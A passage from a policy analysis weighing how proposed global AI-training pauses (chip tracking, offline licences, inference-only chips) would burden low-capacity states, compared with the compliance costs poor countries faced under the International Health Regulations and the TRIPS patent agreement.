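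| Chip-producing states | Tracking new chips from the factory | Monitoring of production | Lost sales to non-parties and frontier developers | A halt to production at factories that members cannot track |
| Data-centre hosts such as Malaysia | A register of many sites and approval for each chip transfer | Foreign inspectors in commercial data centres | Business from large training runs | Loss of chip supplies |
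| Low-capacity states | A new law and a search for small clusters within 120 days | Foreign inspectors at what may be the country's only cluster | Some research, and better models from abroad | Loss of chips, and possibly cloud access, if they stay outside |

Scher and colleagues defend worldwide coverage by estimating how soon other developers would catch up. If the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might reach its level in about six months. If both countries paused, the next closest developer might take a couple of years. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives a reason to think the second estimate is too short. It estimates that China is six to seven months behind the United States, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese developers could not learn from American models and methods. Developers elsewhere probably depend on the leaders too,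 so a pause would slow them as well. If so, low-capacity states could have much longer than 120 days to find their chips without much added risk.

### Licences that run out

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes that the chips themselves enforce part of the limit. The paper, co-written by Joep Meindertsma of the campaign group PauseAI, calls this system a "Compute Pause Button". It compares checking a developer's records after a run to a tax audit, and a chip that cannot exceed its allowance to an employer who deducts income tax before paying wages.

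One of the paper's mechanisms is offline licensing. In the usual version, software built into a chip lets it perform only the number of operations covered by a signed digital licence, and the owner has to load another when it runs out. The chip needs neither an internet connection nor continuous monitoring by an inspector. The paper combines such licences with caps on operations, limits on how chips connect to one another, a global registry, checks on cloud customers and production quotas.

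But a licence that only counts operations cannot distinguish training from use. If the 24 chips in Tanzania only ran finished models for a year, at the same speed as before, they would perform about 3 × 10^23 operations, thirty times the amount at which the MIRI draft requires approval for training. The licence would have to allow enough operations for illegal training, or the owner would need frequent renewals and some other proof of what the chips were doing.

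Chip makers would bear much of the initial administrative cost because they would have to redesign their products and distribute licences. Data-centre hosts such as Malaysia would still have to keep registries and check customers. A low-capacity state would need fewer inspectors, but its universities and hospitals would depend on whoever issued the licences. The penalty could come much faster than sanctions because a cluster would stop when its licence expired, even if the issuer had delayed the renewal by mistake. For the United States and China, the largest loss would again be the models they could no longer train.

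The proposal does not assume that governments are willing to act, and it states that several mechanisms, particularly those that require changes to hardware, are not ready for use. Ansari's estimates for on-chip controls suggest that replacing enough of the world's chips would take years, so governments would need inspectors and registries in the meantime.

### Chips that cannot train

In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions published a working paper on what they call a hardwired pause. The pause would stop production of chips that can train frontier models and replace them with "inference-only" chips, which can run finished models but are not practical for training new ones. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday think such a pause could last a decade or more, depending on how quickly training methods improve (*Cómo podría funcionar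 una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, carried in English by Mint).

According to Wesley Holliday, a Berkeley philosopher, the new chips would restrict certain operations needed for training and specialise in those needed to run a model. Manufacturers could also limit them to approved models. The strictest version builds one model's weights permanently into the circuits. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) reports that the company Taalas already makes such chips and that they produce about 17,000 tokens a second for each user, roughly ten times as many as a GPU. Few customers want a chip that becomes outdated when the next model is released, but the chips would be more attractive if no new models were released for ten years.

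*What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, argues that monitoring a small number of key suppliers would be enough to stop production of new AI chips. The suppliers are easy to find. Each of ASML's most advanced chipmaking machines fills 20 trucks and three cargo planes when shipped, and ASML depends on one German company, Zeiss, for the mirrors. Koopmanschap and Barten write that only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use.

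The governments of the Netherlands, Germany, Taiwan, South Korea, the United States and China would therefore do most of the permanent work. They would have to supervise factories closely, and their companies would lose sales of training chips, though sales of inference chips would replace some of the income. Tanzania would not need an office to approve training runs on the new chips, because the chips would be unsuitable for training. A country that refused to take part could lose its supply of new chips.

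The transition would require more from everyone. Existing training-capable chips would stay in use until enough replacements were available, and governments would have to register nearly all of the existing chips and check that nobody used them for forbidden training. Malaysia would have to check many data centres and eventually re-equip them. Tanzania would have to search for small clusters, as it would under the MIRI draft, at least until manufacturers had replaced the old chips.

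Buyers would also permanently lose any practical way to retrain models if they could buy only inference chips, though they could still run approved ones. The MIRI draft, by contrast, would let the university adapt a model to Swahili without anyone's approval, because the run is about 200 times smaller than the monitoring threshold. Middle-income countries that have started to train their own models would lose the most, while a country that only rents finished models would lose little at first.

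Eichengreen and colleagues suggest internationally governed "scientific preserves", where researchers could use training-capable chips for openly declared work. A preserve could be better than an underused cluster on campus if it admitted the Swahili project and paid for its computing time. If it charged market prices or favoured its main funders' projects, the university would lose control of its research and get little in return.

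### Chips that nobody has found

All three designs require governments to find chips that are already in use. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals and conclude that, as the permitted scale of training falls, this task would be the first to become unmanageable. Small sites look more like ordinary buildings and leave fewer records. According to their comparison, the pause-button paper, which Koopmanschap co-wrote, includes no method for finding hidden chips, while the MIRI draft includes several, from satellites to whistleblowers.

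Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of an estimated 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributed another 1.1 million to China without identifying the owners. The remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown buyers. Most of these are probably in ordinary commercial use, but a small share of them would be enough for a secret training run.

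Satellites can reliably find sites with more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents but may miss smaller ones. According to *Is a pause enforceable?*, a summary of the same research, a pause is therefore enforceable as long as a forbidden run needs more chips than that, though deliberate concealment could raise that number. A hidden site with only 1,000 H100s could reach the MIRI ban's compute limit in about a month, so domestic officials would have to find such sites, even in countries with weak police and customs services.

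A limit near today's frontier would depend much less on these officials. If 100,000 chips took four to six months to train Astra, 10,000 of the same chips would need 40 to 60 months, so a developer would have to hide a large site for years. Scher and colleagues still prefer the low limit because nobody knows at what scale models become dangerous, and better methods keep reducing the operations needed to reach a given capability.

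Fithian expects business records to reveal most existing chips, since a company that spends 10 million dollars on computers will normally report the purchase to claim the tax deduction. The argument works well for the United States. A public university may have no deduction to claim, and a government with a weak tax office may not have reliable records even for private companies. Sellers' records would help, but many chips are resold.

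*The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, raises a more basic objection, that nobody can verify frontier capability and that knowledge cannot be taken back once it has spread. The first point applies only weakly to these designs, which count chips and operations and need not measure what a model can do. The second is more damaging to the MIRI draft's limits on research, because inspectors cannot remove ideas the way they can remove servers.

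### Growing stockpiles and the end of a pause

A pause is stable only if the other parties have time to respond when someone breaks it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) shows how this time can shrink even while everyone complies. Compute keeps growing during the pause, so a country that later decides to cheat needs less time to reach and pass the frontier at which training stopped. If its stock of suitable chips grew tenfold, a run that would have taken 100 days at the start of the pause would take 10 at the end.

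The MIRI draft is exposed to this problem because it keeps existing chips in service and allows monitored production. Scher and colleagues concede that if governments destroyed the chips and dismantled the supply chain, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild them. They chose the more permissive rule to preserve safe uses of current AI. The hardwired pause largely avoids the problem because the stock of training-capable chips would shrink. Universities and small companies would lose these chips too, so they would bear part of the burden of its longer warning time.

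Stockpiled compute also affects what happens when a pause ends. The AI Futures Project, for which Lifland writes, warns that unused compute could lead to extremely fast progress afterwards. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) finds that this faster progress could reduce risk if the pause comes early. In its scenario, a 12-month pause at the start adds 0.028 to a measure of cumulative risk during the pause but reduces it by 0.201 later, because the developer then moves faster through the stages at which it holds more dangerous models. A pause that starts after about month 13 adds more risk than it removes. The model assumes that the danger of advancing rises in proportion to speed. If danger rises more steeply than that, the faster restart could add risk.

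The governments also have to want a pause. Scher and colleagues wrote that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to want one in mid-2025, and they propose starting with transparency and confidence-building. Holliday thinks political will may be the hardest part. The hardwired-pause paper studies only the case where both governments want to stop, provided each can verify that the other has stopped. Fithian expects the necessary verification tools to take some time to become reliable.

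### Ten years with the same suppliers

A long pause would protect companies that already have a good model. Eichengreen and colleagues acknowledge in Mint that frontier developers could become privileged monopolists unless regulation stops them from exploiting their position. But American competition law exists mainly to protect American markets, and a small importing country has little power over a foreign supplier. Chips with built-in weights would make this worse, because a hospital would have to buy new hardware to change models. Approving several models, including some with freely available weights, would preserve more competition.

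Choosing which models to approve would be difficult because, as *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* points out, it is hard to rule out that a model could carry out forbidden research. If governments approved only clearly harmless models, low-capacity states would lose access to the best current systems as well as future ones. *The Closing Window* argues that if governments paused training only after developers had built catastrophically dangerous models, they would also have to monitor small clusters capable of running those models. Countries with few chips would therefore face more inspections.

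Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would mean forgoing some benefits of AI, but reply that people could keep using existing systems and that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would be unacceptable. If the risk is anywhere near that high, the burden of registration is trivial even for low-capacity states, which would gain as much as anyone from preventing extinction. If the risk is very small, a decade without better medical or agricultural models could be the larger loss, particularly in countries with few doctors. The 10 per cent figure comes from expert judgement, and experts disagree widely, so it cannot be used to settle how much a poor country should give up.

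Governments could also abuse powers to search for chips and question researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that a race to superintelligence could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of the technology, which would be a much greater threat to freedom. They propose narrow powers, transparency and multilateral controls. Their comparison addresses the global concentration of power, but it is less reassuring for a researcher in a country with weak courts, whose government could use the search for illegal AI work as a pretext for abuse.

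Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, doubt that the benefits of slowing AI clearly outweigh the drawbacks. They worry that governments would regulate badly and concentrate power in a few companies. If a slowdown became necessary, they would first define the point at which automated AI research poses severe risks. Past that point, governments would give AI companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading existing AI. Countries without such companies would not have to search for chips or approve training runs, but this approach would not stop a government determined to build superintelligence.

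## The International Health Regulations and the capacities every state had to build

The drafts for a worldwide halt would require every state to search for chips, including states that have very few. Since 2007, the International Health Regulations have likewise required every member of the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, to be able to detect, report and contain disease outbreaks. Most members missed the deadline for building these capacities, and no African state met it.

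### What every state must be able to do

The World Health Assembly, in which each WHO member has one vote, adopted the current Regulations in 2005, two years after the SARS outbreak. They cover any event that could spread disease across borders, whereas the 1969 version covered only six diseases, including cholera and plague. WHO regulations bind every member that does not object within a fixed period, without separate ratification. They therefore apply in almost every country, and 197 states are now parties.

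Reporting starts with local health workers, who must notice more illness or death than is normal for the place and season and pass the details upwards. National officials then have 48 hours to assess an urgent report. They ask whether the event is serious, whether it is unusual, whether it could spread abroad, and whether it could lead other countries to restrict travel or trade. If the answer to any two is yes, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours. A government may therefore have to report an event partly because the report is likely to hurt its own economy.

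The surveillance and response abilities needed for this duty are called core capacities. A state needs an office that WHO can reach at any hour, staff who can investigate an outbreak, access to laboratories, an emergency plan, and health controls at its main ports and airports. It may send samples to a laboratory abroad, which helps small countries, but the rest has to work throughout its territory. There is no size or income threshold below which a state is exempt.

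Richer states have a much looser duty to help. In Article 44, states "undertake to collaborate with each other, to the extent possible", on technical support and money. The article names no amount, donor or date, and a poor state's obligations do not depend on receiving help. WHO must assist states that ask, but it cannot make other members pay. Hallas argues in *COVID-19's New Cosmopolitanism* that security and charity were the organising principles of global health law before the pandemic. The Regulations fit that description well, since they made detection a legal duty and left most of the financing to goodwill. Poor states had the same vote as rich ones when the Assembly adopted the Regulations, but they did not secure a firm promise of money.

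### Deadlines that most states missed

States had until June 2012 to build the core capacities. They could get two more years if they showed a need and submitted a plan, and up to another two in exceptional circumstances.

Many governments saw early that the timetable was unrealistic. According to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), some countries warned in 2005 that the capacities would be hard for them to build. People's Health Movement's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* records that, before the deadline, Burundi told a WHO meeting that African states could not possibly meet it, and India asked for more time. Estonia, speaking for the European Union, also expected many countries to fail.

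WHO's *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2015) gives the results for the 193 states that shared the original deadline.

| | June 2012 | November 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Said they had the core capacities | 42 | 64 |
| Asked for more time | 118 | 81 |
| Neither | 33 | 48 |

None of the 47 states in WHO's African region or the 11 in its South-East Asian region met the 2012 deadline. Of the 42 states that did, 36 were in Europe or the Western Pacific. But more than half of the European region's 55 states also missed it, so poverty cannot be the only explanation.

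Requesting more time also took administrative work. In the Americas, 29 of 35 states had needed the first extension. To request the second, a government had to write to WHO's Director-General at least four months ahead and explain its exceptional circumstances, according to PAHO, WHO's regional office for the Americas. In their requests, governments cited staff shortages, natural disasters and decades of war. One mentioned "mass vaccination campaigns competing for resources". In a small health ministry, the same nurses and vehicles may have to serve both the outbreak system and the measles campaign.

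The expert committee that reviewed the extension requests in November 2014 recommended granting all of them. It found that high staff turnover, little national investment and weak international support for the poorest countries had held back progress. It also cited a focus on extending deadlines instead of expanding capacities, a problem the timetable had helped to create.

After the last extensions ended in 2016, states that still lacked the capacities were in breach of the Regulations. The Congressional Research Service's *International Health Regulations Amendments* (2024) notes that WHO has no enforcement authority and that no member had ever used the formal dispute procedure against another. *Failure of Core Capacities under the WHO International Health Regulations*, a legal analysis from the Covid-19 period, reports that about two-thirds of states had still failed to implement the required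 measures.

### Two ways of scoring a country

Governments supplied the figures for 2012 and 2014 themselves, and the review committee warned that the data varied in quality. WHO held a technical consultation on better monitoring in October 2015 (Legge 2025). In 2016 it introduced joint external evaluations, in which a team of foreign experts visits a country, reviews the evidence with national officials and scores each capacity from 1 (no capacity) to 5 (sustainable capacity). These evaluations are voluntary, but every state must still send WHO a self-assessment each year.

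The self-assessment also uses five levels. WHO multiplies the level by 20 to get a percentage, so level 3 becomes 60. The lowest possible score is 20, so a score of 50 does not mean a country has half of what it needs. In the early 2020s, the average was roughly 65 for the world, 50 for the African region and 75 for the European region. WHO's regions are only a rough guide to income, but most low-income countries are in Africa. About 15 years after the Regulations took effect, the African region's average was halfway between level 2 (limited capacity) and level 3 (developed capacity).

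Researchers comparing the two methods have generally found that governments score themselves higher than outsiders score them. The comparison is imperfect because the questions differ and the two assessments often took place in different years. Governments also have reasons to score themselves too high, to protect their reputation, or too low, to support their applications for aid.

Even an accurate score does not predict how a country will handle a pandemic. The United States did well in its external evaluation in 2016 and later recorded more than a million deaths from Covid-19. A rise in scores is therefore weak evidence of lives saved. Age, underlying illness and political decisions also affected the death toll, so it does not show that laboratories and surveillance are useless.

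### What the capacities cost

In *Investing in Global Health Security* (2022), Eaneff, Graeden and colleagues used the benchmarks of the external evaluations to estimate what each of the 196 states then party to the regulations would have to spend to reach level 4, "demonstrated capacity", on every indicator. The total was 124 billion dollars over five years, 66 per cent of it for staff, including health workers and vets.

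That comes to about 25 billion dollars a year, or roughly three dollars for each person in the world. Governments of low-income countries spend roughly ten dollars per person a year on health from their own budgets. If the cost in these countries were near the world average, it would equal almost a third of that spending. The actual cost could be lower because wages are lower, or higher because they have more capacity to build. Level 4 is also an ambitious target, and a country could have a useful system at level 3 for less.

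Staff account for a large share of the costs, which affects what kind of help is useful. A donor can buy a sequencing machine with a single grant, but the technician who runs it needs a salary every year. When the grant ends, the government has to pay that salary or lose the capacity it has built.

Outside help has been substantial but far below the estimated need. The United States was funding health security work in 30 countries by about 2014, according to Legge. The Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank hosts, awarded about 885 million dollars in its first two rounds of grants, in 2023 and 2024. That is less than 4 per cent of one year's estimated cost, although the estimate includes spending that rich countries would cover themselves.

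### Omicron and the travel bans

On 24 November 2021, South Africa reported a new variant of the Covid-19 virus to WHO. Scientists there and in Botswana had found it in samples from earlier that month. WHO named it Omicron two days later. By then Britain had announced that it would halt flights from six southern African countries, and the United States was about to bar most travellers from eight.

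Only two of those eight countries, South Africa and Botswana, had confirmed cases when the United States announced its ban. Belgium, Israel and Hong Kong also had confirmed cases but were not on the American list. Dutch laboratories later found Omicron in samples taken on 19 and 23 November, before South Africa had reported the variant. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that other governments were in effect punishing the country for its skill in detecting variants. Britain removed the countries from its list on 15 December and the United States lifted its ban on 31 December, when Omicron was spreading quickly in both countries. By then southern Africa had lost much of its peak tourist season.

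Governments could reasonably say that they did not yet know how dangerous the variant was, and that even a short delay would let more people get a booster dose. Those reasons could justify some restriction, but they do not explain why the list included Malawi, which had no confirmed case, but not Belgium.

The Regulations gave the affected countries little protection. Under Article 43, a state may go beyond WHO's recommendations if it has scientific grounds and no less restrictive measure would protect it equally well. It must tell WHO its reasons within 48 hours, and WHO can ask it to reconsider, but the state faces no penalty if it refuses. The reporting country gets no compensation. WHO advised against blanket travel bans over Omicron, with little effect. It had described the same problem during the 2014 Ebola epidemic, when travel bans also went beyond its recommendations.

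This was in practice a penalty cost, even though no international body had found anyone in breach. It fell on countries that had reported promptly and on neighbours that had nothing to report. As with the FATF's grey list, other states and businesses determined the size of the loss. The bans gave health ministers a reason to wait for one more laboratory test before reporting. It is hard to tell whether governments have become slower to report as a result, because delays of a few days leave little trace.

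### What the 2024 amendments changed

The Assembly amended the Regulations in June 2024, and the changes took effect for most states on 19 September 2025. Developing countries had asked for a new fund to pay for the core capacities. The amendments instead created a Coordinating Financial Mechanism, which is supposed to analyse what states need, tell them where they can apply for money and attract voluntary contributions. It may help a small ministry that struggles with several donors' application forms, but the text does not oblige anyone to contribute.

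The amendments also add to poor states' obligations. Each state must name a national authority to coordinate its work under the Regulations. The core capacities now include prevention and dealing with misinformation. Every state, rich or poor, must "maintain or increase domestic funding, as necessary", subject to its laws and available resources.

During an emergency, WHO must now work to remove barriers to fair access to medicines and vaccines. It can help states set up local production if they ask, and it can share a manufacturer's technical product file if the manufacturer agrees. Other states must support this work, again subject to their laws and resources.

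Phelan and Gostin (2025) call the amendments the most significant reform since the Regulations were adopted and emphasise that equity and solidarity are now principles for interpreting the text. *Equity and Pandemic Preparedness* (2024), written for the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, also welcomes the changes but describes WHO's power to act on access to health products as limited. The two views are compatible, because a principle can influence later decisions without funding laboratories. On the cost of compliance, though, the wording supports the more cautious reading.

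A new committee of all the parties will oversee implementation, though it may only advise and assist. The United States and the European Union had wanted a stronger check on compliance, but the African states' more cooperative model largely prevailed. The committee had to meet by September 2026 and agree by consensus on how the financial mechanism would work.

Eleven states had rejected the amendments by early 2026, among them the United States, Germany, Canada and Italy. Seven said they needed parliamentary approval first and would withdraw their rejections once they had it. The American objection seems to be political, and the United States has also withdrawn from WHO. For now, therefore, the United States, which used to finance much of this work, is not part of even the amendments' weak new commitments on funding.

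### Vaccines in exchange for pathogens

The Assembly adopted a separate treaty, the Pandemic Agreement, in May 2025 in response to the unequal supply of Covid-19 vaccines. By mid-2021, high-income and upper-middle-income countries had used 75 per cent of the doses, while low-income countries had used 0.5 per cent, according to Eccleston-Turner, Burci and Wenham (2026), in *Trade-Offs in the International Legal Regime*.

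Richer countries prioritised prevention in the negotiations. The European Union proposed detailed duties to monitor diseases in people, animals and the environment together, because many new diseases come from animals. Developing countries objected that such surveillance would be demanding and that the text did not guarantee enough help. They also feared that strict food safety standards would become barriers to their exports. More than sixty non-governmental organisations supported the criticism. Negotiators agreed on much weaker duties, and Eccleston-Turner and colleagues report that developing countries used the issue as a bargaining chip to get better terms on vaccines.

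Those terms are the core of the treaty's Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing system (PABS). A country that finds a dangerous pathogen would quickly give samples and genetic data to a network that WHO manages. Drug companies could use this material to develop products. In return, participating companies would sign contracts with WHO. In a pandemic emergency, each would aim to make 20 per cent of its production of vaccines, tests and treatments available to WHO, at least half as a donation and the rest at affordable prices. WHO would distribute the products according to need.

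People around the world had received about three billion doses by mid-2021. Low-income countries' share was 0.5 per cent, or about 15 million doses, while a 20 per cent share for WHO would have been about 600 million. Companies that had not joined the system would have owed nothing, and low-income countries would not have received all of WHO's doses, but even a tenth of the 600 million would have been four times what they got.

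The system could also reduce the problem that Omicron exposed. A country that shared a new virus could expect vaccines in return, though it might still face travel bans. How much it could count on those vaccines depends on an annex that governments have not finished.

Member states meant to complete the annex for the May 2026 Assembly but ran out of time (WHO, 2026). The Assembly extended the talks to its 2027 session, or to a special session before then, according to PAHO. A seventh round in July ended without agreement. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reported that richer countries wanted researchers and companies to have anonymous access to genetic sequences. Anonymous access would make it hard for WHO to show that a company had used the data and owed something for it. Richer countries fear that conditions on access would slow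 the sharing of samples in an emergency, and they want to protect their companies' patents.

In September the negotiators were still discussing which pathogens, laboratories and databases the system should include. Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026), written for the campaign group Third World Network, describes calm talks that moved slightly closer to agreement, and says some delegations saw no reason to hurry. On 13 November, after the ninth round, WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gave May 2027 as the new target.

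No state can sign the Pandemic Agreement until the Assembly adopts the annex, and the agreement then needs 60 ratifications to take effect. As of late 2026, therefore, neither the prevention duties nor the promise of vaccines binds anyone. Poor states accepted the 2005 duties with only a vague promise of help. This time they have held out for something in return, which means no agreement will be in force if a pandemic starts in the meantime.

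### Why no state was exempt

Defenders of the Regulations argue that an outbreak can begin anywhere, so every gap in surveillance endangers all countries. A rule that exempted poor states would have left out many of the places where an outbreak is most likely to spread unnoticed. The Ebola epidemic in West Africa supports this argument, because the virus circulated in Guinea for about three months before laboratories identified it in March 2014. The epidemic killed more than 11,000 people, nearly all in Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone, and infected people carried the virus to seven other countries. The case for including every country is strong for infectious disease, but whether AI resembles an outbreak in this respect is a separate question.

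However, Guinea already had a legal duty to detect Ebola, and having that duty did not provide the laboratories it needed. The epidemic shows that every country needs the capacity to detect outbreaks, but it is not evidence that setting a deadline gets that capacity built.

Some evidence suggests that the Regulations helped. Between 2012 and 2014, the number of states reporting that they had the core capacities rose from 42 to 64. The review committee found that countries had set up working contact offices, reported outbreaks more openly and improved cooperation between doctors and vets. A common list of capacities also made it easier for donors to see what a country lacked. The committee credited the states, WHO and donor programmes together. The duty applied to every state at once, so there is no comparison group to show how much of the progress the law itself caused. Much of the American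 support came with the Global Health Security Agenda, a separate initiative that began in 2014.

The capacities also benefit the countries that build them. A laboratory that can identify Ebola can also identify cholera, which is more common in many places. A health ministry would therefore have wanted some of the spending on compliance anyway, though perhaps not before malaria treatment or clean water.

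But the defence also implies that other countries should help pay. People in Lagos and Dallas died in 2014 after travellers brought Ebola from Liberia. If surveillance in West Africa protects Nigerians and Americans, their governments have a direct interest in funding it, and the reasoning that justified a binding duty to detect outbreaks would also justify a binding duty to help pay for detection. The Assembly adopted only the duty to detect in 2005, and the amendments have not added a duty to help pay.

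## The TRIPS agreement and the price of one patent standard

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) can punish one another for breaking trade rules, usually by raising tariffs, whereas WHO cannot punish a state that fails to build a laboratory. Since 1995, WTO rules have included standards for patents and copyright under the Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights (TRIPS), which governments signed in 1994. TRIPS set one legal minimum for rich and poor members, and economists have since tried to measure what it costs poor countries to meet it.

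### Minimum standards backed by tariffs

A patent gives an inventor the exclusive right to sell an invention in one country for a limited time. Before TRIPS, each government chose which inventions qualified, and many poorer countries excluded medicines so that local firms could copy them. Rich countries had done the same until fairly late in their development. France introduced patents on medicines in 1960, Germany in 1968 and Switzerland in 1977 (Finger (2000), in *The WTO's Special Burden on Less Developed Countries*).

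TRIPS obliges members to offer patents in every field of technology and to protect them for at least 20 years. The current text, the WTO's *Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights* (2017), also covers copyright, trademarks, industrial designs, chip layouts and trade secrets. Members may give more protection than the minimum but not less, and they must treat foreign owners at least as well as their own citizens. They must also have courts and customs procedures that let owners stop illegal copying.

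A company that thinks a country is breaking these rules has to persuade its own government to complain to the WTO. A panel then decides the case, and if the losing government does not comply, the WTO can let the winner withdraw trade benefits, even in unrelated industries. The United States won such a case against India in 1997. India did not yet have to grant patents on medicines, but it had to accept applications and keep them until it could grant patents, and its system for doing so had no secure legal basis. India changed the law in 1999.

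This penalty is much less useful to a small country. Antigua and Barbuda won a dispute with the United States over online gambling, and in 2013 the WTO allowed it to suspend protection of American intellectual property worth up to $21 million a year. The United States did not change its gambling laws in response. The WTO's appeal court stopped hearing cases in December 2019, so a government that loses before a panel can block the ruling by appealing.

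### Delay as the main concession

Trade agreements often give developing countries lighter obligations, more time to comply, or assistance, an approach known as special and differential treatment. TRIPS mostly gives them more time.

| Group of members | Original deadline | Deadline now |
|---|---|---|
| Developed countries | January 1996 | Passed |
| Developing countries and former planned economies | January 2000 | Passed |
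| Developing countries, for products they had not previously patented | January 2005 | Passed |
| Least-developed countries | January 2006 | July 2034 |

The last group consists of countries on a United Nations list based on income, health, education and economic vulnerability. Article 66, reproduced in UNCTAD's *Transitional Periods*, justifies their delay by citing their "economic, financial and administrative constraints" and requires members to extend it when these countries make a reasoned request. They have had to ask repeatedly, and members granted general extensions in 2005, 2013 and 2021. In 2021 they asked for the delay to cover each country for as long as it stayed on the list and for 12 years afterwards. Members gave them 13 years instead, and a country loses the delay as soon as it leaves the list (WTO's *Extension of the Transition Period under Article 66.1* (2021)). A separate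 delay for patents on medicines runs until January 2033.

Rich countries lose little from a delay, and a poor government avoids the expense while it lasts but gains no new capacity. The groups are also crude. Kenya is not on the UN list, so it had the same deadline as Brazil, although its administration was much smaller.

Some governments did not use all the time they had to comply. Most French-speaking countries in West and Central Africa share one patent office, and they adopted TRIPS-level protection in 2002 through the treaty that governs it. Most of these countries were on the UN list of least developed countries and could have waited. A government can copy a rich country's patent law without the specialist lawyers it would need to write one that takes advantage of every exception. Finger makes a similar point about developing countries in general. A government that designed its own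 system would have had to pay for the design and then perhaps defend it in a dispute.

### One package, to accept or refuse

Governments negotiated TRIPS in the Uruguay Round, the trade talks that ran from 1986 to 1994 and created the WTO. The United States, Europe and Japan wanted the agreement, and Brazil and India strongly opposed it. Finger and Nogues (2001), in *The Unbalanced Uruguay Round Outcome*, describe the round as a grand bargain in which rich countries reduced import barriers, particularly on textiles and farm products, and poorer ones adopted new domestic rules on services and intellectual property.

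Under the previous trade system, a country could decline to sign an agreement, such as one on customs procedures, and still benefit when others applied it. The WTO ended that choice by requiring members to accept almost all the agreements together. A government that objected to TRIPS could avoid it only by staying out of the WTO, and it would then have lost secure access to its main export markets.

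Few of the poorest countries had much influence on the package. According to Finger, only 11 of the 29 least-developed countries in the WTO around 1999 had a delegation in Geneva, where the negotiations took place. The delegations were small and often had little contact with the ministries that would have to apply the rules. The benefits also came late, since rich countries had until 2005 to remove their textile quotas, while most developing countries had to comply with TRIPS by 2000.

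### The 150 million dollar estimate

Finger and Schuler (1999), in *Implementation of Uruguay Round commitments*, estimated the administrative cost from World Bank projects in three areas that the new agreements covered: customs valuation, intellectual property, and sanitary measures for food, animals and plants. They concluded that a country would need to spend about 150 million dollars to meet its obligations under the three agreements. That was more than a year's development budget in eight of the twelve least-developed countries for which they found figures.

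The $150 million total appears to be the sum of a few projects in fairly advanced developing countries. Customs reform had some 16 parts, and each could cost more than $2.5 million, or about $40 million together. Mexico had spent more than $30 million on intellectual property laws and enforcement, and Argentina had spent more than $80 million on plant and animal health. If so, TRIPS accounts for about a fifth of the total.

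Finger thinks the cost could be higher in the least-developed countries, because they start from further behind. But the estimate may also be too high. Argentina spent its 80 million dollars to get its meat, fruit and vegetables accepted in rich countries. The sanitary agreement did not require this, because it only regulates the measures a country applies at its own border. None of the sanitary projects the two economists reviewed listed compliance with WTO rules among its aims. So the 150 million is better understood as the cost of systems that meet rich-country standards than as the minimum cost of obeying the law.

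Their argument about priorities doesn't depend on the exact figure. Customs offices in poor countries often had complicated procedures, badly paid officials and border posts without electricity or telephones. The customs agreement dealt only with how officials should value imported goods, which Finger calls perhaps an inch of a yard of problems. He accepts that these countries needed better customs, food safety and intellectual property systems, but thinks most of them would have got a much better return from basic education, particularly for girls. By his count, 80 or 90 of the WTO's 109 developing and transition members were violating the three agreements in January 2000.

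The agreements suggested that rich countries give technical assistance but did not require it. Poor states accepted firm duties in return for vague promises, an exchange later repeated in the International Health Regulations.

### Payments to foreign patent owners

A patent law also costs a country money after its patent office is running, because it raises the price of protected products. Suppose a medicine costs one dollar to make, and 100 patients would buy it at that price. With a patent, the owner charges five dollars and 40 patients still buy it. Together, those 40 pay the owner 160 dollars more than before, and if the owner is foreign, this money leaves the country. The other 60 patients go without the medicine, and their loss doesn't appear in any payment figures. In the terms used for compute rules, the extra payments and the missed treatment are both access costs.

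McCalman (2001), in *Reaping what you sow*, estimated the payments by calculating how much more the same inventions would earn if every country protected them at the TRIPS standard. The model infers the value of patents from where inventors apply for them, since applying costs money. The United States gained the most. Developing countries paid much of the cost, but Canada, Britain and Japan also paid large amounts.

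The World Bank's *Global Economic Prospects 2002* used the same general approach and produced larger figures. American patent owners would gain about 19 billion dollars a year, net of what Americans paid to foreigners, while South Korea would lose about 15 billion and China about 5 billion. Japan lost money in McCalman's estimate but gained in the World Bank's. The estimates agree that the United States gains, but the results for other countries are quite sensitive to the data used. The estimates also assume that stronger patents lead to no new inventions, so they measure only payments for existing ones.

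A more complete model in *Trade, Innovation and Optimal Patent Protection* (Hémous, Lepot and colleagues, 2026) suggests smaller effects. It includes both the higher prices that patents cause and the extra innovation they encourage. The paper uses patent applications and trade flows to estimate how long a patent effectively lasts in each country, given both the law and weak enforcement. It then simulates two changes from 2015 conditions. In the first, China, India, Brazil, Russia, Mexico and South Africa return to their 1992 levels of patent protection, before TRIPS. In the second, every country with weaker protection than the United States adopts the American level.

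| | Effective patent life, 1992 | Effective patent life, 2015 | Welfare if the six return to 1992 levels | Welfare if all match the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 9.6 years | 12.5 years | −0.10% | +0.99% |
| China | 4.9 years | 7.4 years | +0.48% | −0.30% |
| India | 2.3 years | 4.5 years | +0.20% | −0.51% |
| Rest of the world | 10 months | 9 months | −0.10% | −1.04% |
| World, counting each person equally | | | +0.07% | −0.65% |

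The lifetimes follow from the model's estimates of how quickly protection ends. The welfare changes are expressed as equivalent permanent changes in consumption. Without the patent reforms that China and India made after 1992, both countries would be slightly better off and the United States would be slightly worse off.

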